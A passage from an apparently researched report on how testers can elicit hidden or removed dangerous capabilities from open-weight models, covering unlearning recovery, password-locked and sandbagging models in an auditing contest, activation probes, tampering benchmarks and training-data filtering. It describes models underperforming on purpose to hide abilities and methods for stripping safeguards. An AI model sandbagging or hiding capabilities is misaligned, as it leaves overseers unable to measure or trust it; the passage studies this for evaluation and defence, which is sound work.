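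Repeated runs on held-out questions don't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an example. Testers can't directly test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI, so they may check instead whether a model can help the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Passing that test is much easier than making the weapon. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a test can also underestimate a model. In their example, a score of 60% on a standard set of security questions predicts the score on similar questions, but the model might do much better on real tasks, where it has more freedom.

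Expert baselines help show whether a test stands in well for the real task. Testers give the same test to people who have the skill and people who don't. If professional penetration testers average 80 on a hacking test and computer science students average 25, a threshold of 60 helps distinguish skilled people from unskilled ones. If both groups average about 60, the test isn't measuring the skill. Even a model that matches the experts' score may not be able to do the real task. Wang and Heckel found that models became about as accurate as doctors on a test of clinical cases after some training on the test's format, but the test asks only for a diagnosis from written records, which is just part of a doctor's work.

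### Separating the model's skill from the tester's teaching

Even a valid score of 65 after fine-tuning does not show how much of the skill came from the model and how much from the fine-tuning. As the tester's resources B grow, the measured capability C(M, B) depends less on the model M, until every model is in breach and the result reflects only those resources. This problem is especially awkward for a model whose developer filtered hazardous material out of its training data.

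A limit on B helps, but the choice of unit matters. According to Casper and colleagues, testers can measure an attack in training steps, text processed, computing power or effort, among other things. They point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that resists such an attack is not necessarily secure.

A better remedy is to give the same training to a comparison model that the ban permits. If M is the new model and P the permitted one, the new model's contribution is C(M, B) minus C(P, B). Testers have only lower bounds on both, so the difference between the measured scores is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

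Researchers developed this method for a more ordinary problem. Some models score well on a benchmark because their training happened to prepare them for that kind of task. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. After adjusting for the computing power used in training, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data, and the lead shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

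They also checked the method on a gap they had created. They trained one copy of each older model on the task data and left another unchanged, which produced a gap much like the original. When they trained both groups further on the same data, that gap disappeared too.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) applied equal training to 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means identical order. This suggests that comparing models after equal training measures something stable about them.

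Equal training doesn't erase every difference between models. Wang and Heckel compared a mathematics model with versions that other developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average in the original reports, and nearly all of that lead vanished once every model had received the same kind of training. But one version, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs, stayed ahead. This matters because the method has to preserve real differences to detect a model that adds a dangerous capability. However, all three studies used harmless tests and fairly small models, so expecting the same result for hazardous skills is an extrapolation.

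### A worked example

Suppose a ban sets a threshold of 60 on a 100-question hacking test. A new open model, Osprey, scores 20 as released, 45 after testers remove its refusals, and 65 after specialist training in hacking. An older model, Wren, which the regulator permits, scores 40 without refusals and 62 after the same training. These numbers are invented, and we assume the tests are valid.

| What the ban counts | Score for Osprey | Result |
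|---|---|---|
| The model as released | 20 | No breach shown |
| The model with safeguards off | 45 | No breach shown |
| The model after modification, with specialist training outside the budget | 45 | No breach shown |
| The model after modification, with specialist training inside the budget | 65 | Breach |
| What the model adds to a permitted model after the same training | 65 − 62 = 3 | Depends on how large an addition the ban allows |

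"No breach shown" doesn't prove compliance, because the 45 is a lower bound and a better prompt might take Osprey over 60 without any training.

If the budget includes specialist training, both Osprey and Wren are in breach. The regulator would have to withdraw its permission for Wren or explain why it treats two models over the same threshold differently. Osprey's developer would prefer to compare the two models. The training added 20 points to Osprey's score and 22 to Wren's, so it helped both about equally, and anyone who wanted a score of 62 could already get it from Wren.

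Whether that is a good defense depends on the wording of the ban. If the law covers models that "can easily be modified" to have the skill, and the training counts as easy, it makes no difference whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. The 3-point gap then counts against Wren and does not help Osprey. If the law covers only models that already have the skill, the developer has a strong case, because the highest score anyone has gotten from Osprey without teaching it to hack is 45.

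The 3-point gap might be due to chance. With 100 questions per model, two equally good models could easily score 10 points apart. Testers would need roughly 2,000 questions per model to distinguish 3 points from zero, or fewer if both models answered the same questions and the testers compared them question by question. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a comparison of 26 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, makes this kind of comparison with a paired bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random redraws of the shared tasks and reports the range of results. The study also gives every model enough messages to finish its work, since a gap could otherwise arise because one model ran out of turns.

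A rule that permits small additions can also fail if the comparison model keeps changing. Suppose the regulator permits Osprey because it adds only 3 points to Wren's score, then permits the next model because it adds only 3 to Osprey's. After ten such releases, the score after training would be 30 points higher, although no single model had added more than 3. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound in this way. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with Wren.

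## Experiments on finding hidden capabilities with and without access to weights

Researchers who hide an ability in a model, or try to remove one, know how well the model scored before the change, whereas a regulator testing a new model has no such baseline. Researchers can measure how much each kind of access adds by comparing this baseline with what testers recover by prompting alone and by changing the weights.

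### Recovering knowledge after unlearning

Che and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training intended to remove particular knowledge and keep the rest. They saved each method's model at eight points during training and added one model that another team had published, which made 65 versions to attack.

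Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The researchers wrote one prompt by hand and searched automatically for the others. Of the six tampering attacks, two altered the model's internal activity as it ran, one deleted some of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. Every attack had to work on any question in the test, so that a higher score would reflect knowledge of biology rather than a trick for forcing one particular answer.

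The table shows the version from each method that best combined forgetting with general ability. The last column is a conversation score out of 10, which drops if unlearning damages the model as a whole.

| Unlearning method | What it does | After unlearning | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
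| Gradient Difference | Trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on other text | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | Scrambles internal activity on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU + LAT | Does the same while simulating attacks on internal activity | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | Pushes internal activity on hazardous text toward random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
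| ELM | Trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation Rerouting | Diverts internal activity on hazardous topics in an unrelated direction | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | Trains the model against a simulated fine-tuning attacker | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | Blocks the patterns of activity that hazardous answers depend on most | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

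With prompts alone, no unlearned model in the table scored above 39%. Tampering raised seven of the eight above 55% and restored the ELM model to its original score. Under a ban with a threshold of 50%, testers would have found seven breaches by tampering and none with prompts alone. The TAR model was the exception, but it could barely hold a conversation, so its resistance to tampering is of little use.

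Even these prompt scores probably overstate how much a tester could recover without the weights. The two strongest of the five prompt attacks were automated searches that used gradients, which a tester can compute only with the weights.

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, where a step is one update of the weights. Their appendix lists four of the nine fine-tuning runs at 25 or 50 steps, so "within 16" slightly overstates the speed. But the finding doesn't depend on the longer runs, because a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. That step used biology text with the hazardous material left out, so it is unlikely to have taught the model the answers.

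Each automated prompt search ran the model between 630 and 25,600 times. A modification budget that counts only computing power could therefore allow the fine-tuning that restores the knowledge but rule out the prompt searches, which mostly fail to restore it.

### What one attack's result predicts about another

Three factors explain 89% of the variation between attacks, and the largest separates two of the fine-tuning attacks from all the others. The success rates of the prompt attacks were closely correlated, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. So if five prompt attacks fail, a tester has only slightly more evidence than after one failure, and would learn more from a single fine-tuning run than from a sixth prompt attack.

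Tampering results also helped predict how well the best prompt attack would do. Che and colleagues predicted its success from the results of four attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering. Including tampering didn't consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack. It seems useful mainly for predicting the worst case, which is the case that matters for a ban.

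Fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. However, most of the 65 are snapshots from eight training runs on one original model, so the evidence is closer to eight cases than to 65.

The fine-tuning score is a rough upper bound on what somebody could get from the same model, on the same test, with a single prompt. The bound may not hold for long conversations. Che and colleagues also tried to make nine other versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests, most of them versions trained to refuse robustly. The tampering attacks generally did not exceed the success rate of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs.

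The estimate also carries over poorly to a different test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has its own evaluation of hazardous biology, and models that did well on WMDP-Bio tended to do well on it (a correlation of 0.64). But once the researchers had allowed for that correlation, success at tampering on WMDP-Bio was, for most attacks, only weakly related to scores on the institute's test. This seriously limits what one multiple-choice exam can show. A tester could correctly report that fine-tuning restores 40 points on the exam and still know little about how the model would do on another test of the same subject, let alone in a laboratory.

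### Abilities locked behind a password

When tampering fails to restore a model's score, as with TAR, the unlearning may have hidden the knowledge well or may have destroyed it. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by keeping a way to switch the ability back on.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion weights to answer as well as they could if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Without the password, the models wrote bad code and got math problems wrong. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without using the password, and compared the resulting scores with those the models got with it.

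Fine-tuning on good examples usually worked. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often fell well short of what they could do with the password, however many examples were used. This is a problem when a model is better than its testers at the banned task, since nobody could write examples good enough to bring out everything it can do.

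Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. This method requires a way to check answers but no examples. It recovered most of the ability at coding and at explaining bugs in code when the locked model started at a reasonable level. It did much worse on math, where the locked model had learned to imitate a model so weak that it almost never got a right answer. A tester who relies on this method can therefore miss an ability if the locked model almost never succeeds at the task.

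Training on examples from one area of math unlocked the others, and some models locked on both coding and math recovered both after training on only one. Locks of this kind may be shallow, though. In a toy version of the experiment, the researchers built the lock into a tiny model from the start of its training instead of adding it afterward, and unlocking then took two to four times as much data. They also made no special effort to make the models resist clever prompts, so the study isn't a fair test of prompting.

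### An audit of five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that did test prompting. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated a model with 8 billion weights unless they received a password. Cedar did this on most tasks and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three had no hidden capabilities, but two had odd behaviors, such as switching languages, that might look suspicious. A second team had to work out which models were underperforming on purpose.

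In the first phase, the second team could read transcripts, try prompts and inspect activations, but not train the models. After up to 160 person-hours, it classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was not one of the three.

Much of the testers' error came from prompting. They tried more than 16 prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a model with hidden capabilities to improve more than one without them. But some prompts raised the scores of models without hidden capabilities by as much or more, and Cedar, which had them, improved less than some models that didn't. The only useful result was an 8-point gain for Oak on the hacking exercises.

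In the second phase the team could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single worked example always raised its score above the one it reached with the password. The team now identified Cedar correctly and cleared one of the honest models, but it had no time to train Oak on a hacking exercise and wrongly cleared that model. It finished with two right out of five. After the contest, the researchers trained Oak on one example, which raised its hacking score by about 35 percentage points.

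Two out of five is a poor result for detecting deliberate underperformance, but enforcers of a capability ban only need to find out how well a model can perform, not show that it was hiding anything. Fine-tuning did this for both models that had a hidden ability, while prompting was unreliable.

The recovered scores can overstate how much ability a model was hiding. Oak's password raises its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain came from something other than removing the lock. One of the honest models gained 10 points on hard science questions after the same kind of training. Most of the models also became nearly unbeatable at tic-tac-toe after seeing one game, but the computer opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the winning moves rather than by playing well.

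The choice of training material mattered a lot here too. An example from the science test raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking. Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no hidden ability came back, and scores on most tasks dropped. They note that this kind of training had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (2025) by Hofstätter and colleagues, which also found that a few examples can unlock a password-locked ability. Taylor and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier researchers often using training material much closer to the test.

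This result is a problem for a ban based on what a model can do with its safeguards removed, because a tester could remove every refusal from Oak, get a low hacking score and miss the ability.

Taylor and colleagues warn that planted abilities may be easier to recover than ones a model hides for its own reasons. Nobody had trained Cedar or Oak to resist further training. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that earlier planted abilities were fairly easy to bring out. They also built a new one that withstood prompting and some kinds of further training. Failing to recover an ability is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there.

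### What activations add

White-box access also lets a tester read a model's internal activity, called activations, without changing the weights. The clearest evidence that activations can reveal knowledge missing from a model's answers concerns facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) counts a model as having hidden knowledge if some function of its activations ranks possible answers to a question more accurately than any function of its output probabilities, and it found strong signs of such knowledge. In the most striking cases, as summarized in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a model ranked the correct answer highest internally but consistently failed to give it.

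This is about as close as researchers have come to showing an ability from activations alone, and the ability is narrow. The model picks the right answer from a set of candidates, and researchers can confirm this only if they already know the answer. Breaking into a network takes a long series of actions that depend on one another. A probe might show that the model recognizes a weakness in a server, but someone would still have to run the model to find out whether it could exploit that weakness.

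It's also unclear how often a tester needs the activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a probe that, given a random valid conclusion and a random sabotaged one, would rate the valid one higher 96% of the time. But when the researchers traced the model's verdict from its internal activity toward its answer, the verdict persisted until the last step. They conclude that the knowledge "is not hidden". If that holds more widely, a tester could recover some of this knowledge without the activations, by scoring the model's output probabilities more carefully.

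The contest between the two teams is a better guide to how activations work in an audit, because the testers didn't know the answer in advance. They used a deception probe trained on statements a model made when told to be honest or dishonest. The probe's readings for Cedar were high across many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that the readings fell when Cedar received its password. The probe had detected a real signal that prompting had missed, but the testers didn't trust it enough to act on it.

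They had good reasons to be cautious about the probe. Double negatives and repeated answer options triggered it, and one of the honest models often produced both. Oak's readings were no higher when it was underperforming than when it wasn't. Even on Cedar, the probe tended to indicate more deception in tic-tac-toe when the model played correctly than when it blundered.

After the contest, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into features that people can label. Cedar and Oak had some suspicious-looking features related to errors and hedging. However, the original Llama model, which wasn't hiding anything, had a feature for refusing unethical requests that was prominent even when it answered ordinary test questions. A tester who saw that feature in a model under audit might well have taken it as evidence that the model was hiding something.

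Tools that describe activations in words have a similar weakness. Researchers can train one language model to answer questions about another's internal activity, which should make the readings easier to use. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that such a tool can develop blind spots for particular concepts, including those an auditor trained it to find.

To apply a ban with a threshold, the testers needed to measure how good Cedar was at hacking, which they did by fine-tuning it and running the tests again. Even a perfect probe for deception would have shown only that Cedar was hiding something. Activations are useful for deciding which models and tasks to fine-tune and retest, but so far they have rarely established more than that.

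By contrast, when testers alter the internal activity, the model produces answers they can score. Taylor and colleagues tried a crude version of this by adding random noise to the weights to try to disrupt whatever caused the underperformance. On tasks where a model was underperforming, its best score with noise was on average 9% higher than without. But the best score also rose by 4% on tasks where the model was already doing its best, so a modest gain is weak evidence that a model is underperforming.

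### Differences between models and kinds of tampering

An experiment on one or two models doesn't show whether others would respond the same way. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had trained to resist it. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. For each kind of tampering, they tried many variations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge.

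Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The most effective kind of fine-tuning averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 models, but the other five kinds that used harmful material averaged between 0.76 and 0.82. Altering internal activity without changing the weights was much less effective on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, but less.

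A model's training before tampering affected the results in ways that are hard to predict. Hossain and colleagues compared base models, which have had only their initial training, with versions that the developers had trained further as assistants. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the assistant versions were usually somewhat less harmful after tampering. For example, the assistant with 4 billion weights averaged 0.76 for harmfulness under malicious attacks, while the base model averaged 0.84. The pattern was reversed among Meta's Llama 3 models, whose assistant versions refused about as often as the base models after tampering but gave better answers when they complied.

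TamperBench's score rates how convincing an answer is without checking that it would work, so a fluent and detailed answer could score highly and still be wrong. The results are good evidence that refusals are easy to remove, but weak evidence that they were hiding a dangerous ability in any of these models.

The limit on lost general knowledge was essential. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B complied freely, but its score on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. A tester looking for a banned capability could damage a model like this, record a low score and wrongly conclude that the model never had the capability. Testing general ability before and after tampering would reveal the damage.

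Most of the evidence comes from small models. The main TamperBench results cover models with up to 8 billion weights, and Che and colleagues used only one original model of that size. Gpt-oss-120b has more than 14 times as many weights. The few results for larger models don't suggest that size protects them. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues got compliance scores of 0.86 from Qwen3-32B and 0.93 from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 from the versions with 8 billion weights. But compliance scores don't establish whether a few examples would be enough to bring out a difficult skill in a much larger model.

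Training models to resist tampering helped mainly when the attacker was weak. A defense called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under an attack deliberately limited to a little training on mostly harmless material. Under a full-strength attack, every defended model in the same comparison scored at least 0.82.

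## Experiments on whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates it

When fine-tuning raises a new model's score from 30% to 60%, a regulator can't tell from the scores alone whether the training revealed an ability or created it. To find out, the regulator can fine-tune an otherwise identical model that was never trained on the subject. If the new model reaches 60% after 20 steps and the comparison model needs 5,000, then 20 steps are too few to teach the subject, so the new model must have had most of the ability already. If both models need 5,000 steps, the fine-tuning probably created the ability in both.

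### A model and its untaught twin

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built models that allow this kind of comparison. All had the same design, 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of training text. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which the researchers had removed documents related to biological threats.

The strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. That removed about 8% of the general web text and 9% of the more specialized material used at the end of training. A weaker version sent the flagged documents in the specialized material to a small classifier, which let about half of them back in. In the more varied of two trials, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the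 computing power needed for training, even in the most demanding version.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test from the unlearning experiments, but they didn't trust it in its original form. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all chose the right answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. The researchers dropped those 405 questions. They also used a harder format, in which the model sees and rates each possible answer separately. Guessing would score 25% in either format.

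| Model | Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43% | 36% | 45% |
| Strong filter | 35% | 24% | 43% |
| Weak filter | 34% | 27% | 45% |

On the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their other abilities look intact. On average across four general tests, the strongly filtered model scored half a point below the unfiltered one, and the weakly filtered model scored nearly two points above it. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge of hazardous biology, so even the largest gap in knowledge is only 12 points.

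A filtered model might also score badly because it has had less training on this kind of test. To check, the researchers used the equal-training method described earlier, giving the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one the same extra training on harmless multiple-choice questions. Both gained about 2 points, and a gap of nearly 10 points remained, which supports the view that the filtered model lacks knowledge of the subject.

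O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The collection included papers that the test's writers had used as sources for their questions, so this was closer to teaching the models new material than to recovering knowledge they already had. The researchers report "substantial resistance" throughout the fine-tuning, which was more than ten times as much training as earlier defenses had withstood.

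Training on harmless text gave a clearer result. The researchers applied circuit breaking (the representation rerouting used in the unlearning experiments) to the unfiltered model, then fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles that were not specifically about biological threats. The defense soon stopped working, but the same training did not change the filtered models' scores. Wikipedia articles are unlikely to have taught the answers, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken model must have been there all along.

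O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, expecting that training on the result would lower the filtered models' scores further. The scores often rose instead, even though false statements can't teach a model the right answers. The researchers suspect that the text made the models more attuned to biology, and so better at exploiting clues in the questions. Some of the gain in a worst-case test could have the same cause. That part of the gain would reflect neither knowledge the model already had nor knowledge the tester supplied.

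### Training on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided the expense of training a twin from scratch. They collected facts that are no help in guessing one another. For example, knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help with the year of an unrelated event. They applied an unlearning method to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The retraining can't have taught the model the facts in the test, so if it can now recall them, the unlearning had only hidden them.

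Researchers tested three unlearning methods on knowledge that the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model had learned in its original training. Where unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact, retraining brought the unlearned model to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. So most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

Deeb and Roger are skeptical of counting training steps instead. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can tell just from a model regaining its score after 50 steps whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. A twin model supplies that baseline, but few developers have one.

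Deeb and Roger's method works only for facts that are independent of one another, and skills mostly aren't independent. A model that practices breaking into nineteen networks will probably get better at breaking into a twentieth, whether or not it had any hidden ability to begin with. Even WMDP had to be pruned before they could use it, because some questions relied on skills and others reused the same information.

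### Defenses added after training

Filtering has to happen before training, but most research has gone into defenses that a developer can add to a finished model, and these have a poor record. The best-known early attempts are RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024. RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes TAR as the first method to prove robust under the paper's red-teaming.

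Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested both defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. For RepNoise, they used the developers' model, code and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples. The original code had always kept the same order, but they shuffled the examples randomly for each of five runs. They found that this kind of randomness alone could make either defense fail, as could running the same attack with different training software or slightly changing the wording around the test questions.

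Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings on safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover an hour-long attack or the use of explosives. Surviving 5,000 steps of fine-tuning is similarly limited evidence of a defense's strength. The developers of RepNoise and TAR claimed resistance only to fine-tuning, but either defense could still fail in retests that used only fine-tuning.

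Two years later, little had changed. According to the 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams run the attacks, the longest resistance the reviewers know of is several hundred training steps. Defenses that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency, as TAR did in the unlearning experiments.

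The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the people who built the filter. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested the strongly filtered model alongside a range of unlearned models. They trained each model on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions, tested it on 255 others, and counted the training steps it took to pass 60% accuracy. They repeated this with smaller and larger updates to the weights at each step. The table gives averages over three runs for some of the models.

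| Model | Score before training | Steps to pass 60%, smaller updates | Steps to pass 60%, larger updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defense | 48% | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 23 |
| Representation Rerouting | 25% | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 33% | 30 | 33 |
| Gradient Difference | 23% | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | 66 | 66 |
| Strong filter, no added defense | 41% | Not reached in 510 (48%) | 126 |

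The filtered model resisted fine-tuning the longest, even though it started well ahead of the unlearned models. This fits the idea that unlearned models retain suppressed knowledge while the filtered model has to acquire it, although 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000.

I don't think this refutes *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams ran quite different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues trained on papers and removed the most guessable questions from the test. Rosati and colleagues trained on questions from the test itself, so their models could learn clues to the answers as well as the biology, and some of the training questions may have shared information with the held-out ones. Better test-taking probably explains part of the rise to 60%. Even so, a regulator that used WMDP-Bio as its official test, with a threshold of 60%, would have found the filtered model in breach after 126 steps of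 fine-tuning.

The table doesn't measure how much of Llama's knowledge was latent either. Llama is stronger overall than the filtered model and may simply learn faster. The right comparison for the filtered model is its unfiltered version.

### Slow training is not ignorance

Rosati and colleagues also explain why defenses that work by slowing fine-tuning can't be relied on. Training steps that are too large wreck a model, and the largest safe step depends on how sharply the model's errors change when its weights change. A defender can alter the weights so that only tiny steps are safe, with almost no change to the model's answers. The team built such a defense, called SpecDef. When SpecDef was set strong enough, ordinary fine-tuning ruined the protected models within a few dozen steps without teaching them the subject.

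They then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model larger, and that the extra computation needed grows only in proportion to the added size. The proof covers a broad class of defenses that slow training in this way. In an experiment on a small model, the attacker needed between four and ten times as many weights, depending on the strength of the defense. At the highest strength, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which would inconvenience an amateur but not a well-funded team.

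SpecDef also makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates it. Rosati and colleagues applied it to a Llama model that had not undergone unlearning. The model retained its knowledge of biology, yet fine-tuning it failed. A tester who counted training steps might have concluded that the model had almost no such knowledge. Slow relearning is evidence that a model lacks knowledge only if the comparison model differs from it in training data and nothing else.

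### What relearning costs

Steps are an awkward unit for a modification budget because one step can cover a handful of examples or more than a hundred. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor. It used roughly 0.06% as much text as the original training.

Casper and colleagues' estimate that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars therefore seems about right on cost but optimistic on time for this setup. It ran around ten steps a minute, so thousands of steps would take hours, though an attacker could rent more processors. At the same pace, the 126 steps that took the filtered model past 60% would take under 15 minutes.

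The need for computing power therefore does little to protect even the filtered model from fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data may be the main obstacle. Creating the WMDP tests and accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000, and the researchers suggest that comparable data for a fine-tuning attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Actual hazardous material could be harder to assemble than WMDP's fairly harmless substitutes.

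This is plausible, but nobody has measured how the effort spent on such data relates to what a model learns from it. Only the first person to produce the data bears the expense, since others can download the data, or a model already trained on it, once either is published. If a budget counts only computing power, a filtered model would be rated easy to modify. If it also counts the cost of data, the rating depends on which data and models are already public at the time.

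### Information supplied in the input

A model that never learned a subject can still use information about it in the input. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions, which a language model wrote from the abstracts (short summaries) of biology papers. The questions were designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the input.

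Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models kept them from answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But none of the defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts.

If a capability ban counts everything a model can do with a document the tester supplies, it covers almost any model that can read, because the test in *Deep Ignorance* is essentially one of reading comprehension. The person asking could also read the abstract themselves. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that where a model could look up hazardous information with a search tool, a human could probably use the same tool directly, so the model adds little.

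That argument is much weaker for complicated work. A difficult project may require finding dozens of papers, noticing which ones are wrong and adapting a method when it fails. A model that can do this gives real help, even if it has never read the papers before. Human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their own field. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, which would make a filtered model a poorer research assistant, but they know of no direct test in large models.

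A workable rule would let testers give the model any document the assumed attacker could easily get, but require tasks that a non-expert with the same documents usually fails. The score would then reflect what the model contributes. Excluding documents altogether would be a mistake for open models, since nobody can stop a user from pasting in a textbook.

### Filtering as a developer's defense

For factual knowledge in small models, researchers can now tell fairly well whether fine-tuning revealed what the model already knew or taught it something new. They can compare the model with a twin trained without the relevant data, or fine-tune it on some facts and test it on others. Of these methods, only the twin can be used for skills, and it is expensive. One training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 processors, for a model well behind other open models of its size. A developer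 of a leading model would have to pay for its largest training run twice, or train a pair of small models and argue that the result applies to the large one. O'Brien and colleagues list the effect of scale among the questions still to study.

How much filtering helps a developer in a dispute depends on the ban. If the ban covers abilities that a model already has, and a filtered model scores high after fine-tuning, the developer could use an unfiltered twin and an outside team's test results to argue strongly that fine-tuning created the ability. This evidence would help little if the ban covers models that somebody can "easily" modify, because $100 of computing and a ready-made dataset might be enough to add the ability.

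The developer would also have to show that the filter worked. When *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A regulator can't give much weight to a company's statement that it "filtered for safety", especially since filtering did little for gpt-oss.

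The subject of the ban also matters. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. They found that another team's models, trained on text filtered for harmful content, were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. Filtering is therefore a poor defense when the ban covers behavior. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science or engineering than for niche topics.

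Hacking ability is even harder to filter out, because the knowledge needed to attack a network is largely the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. If a developer removed hacking material from the training data and was later accused of releasing a model that can break into networks, it could not defend itself simply by citing the biology results.

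## The worst-case test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presents the results. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which only describes how the released version behaves.

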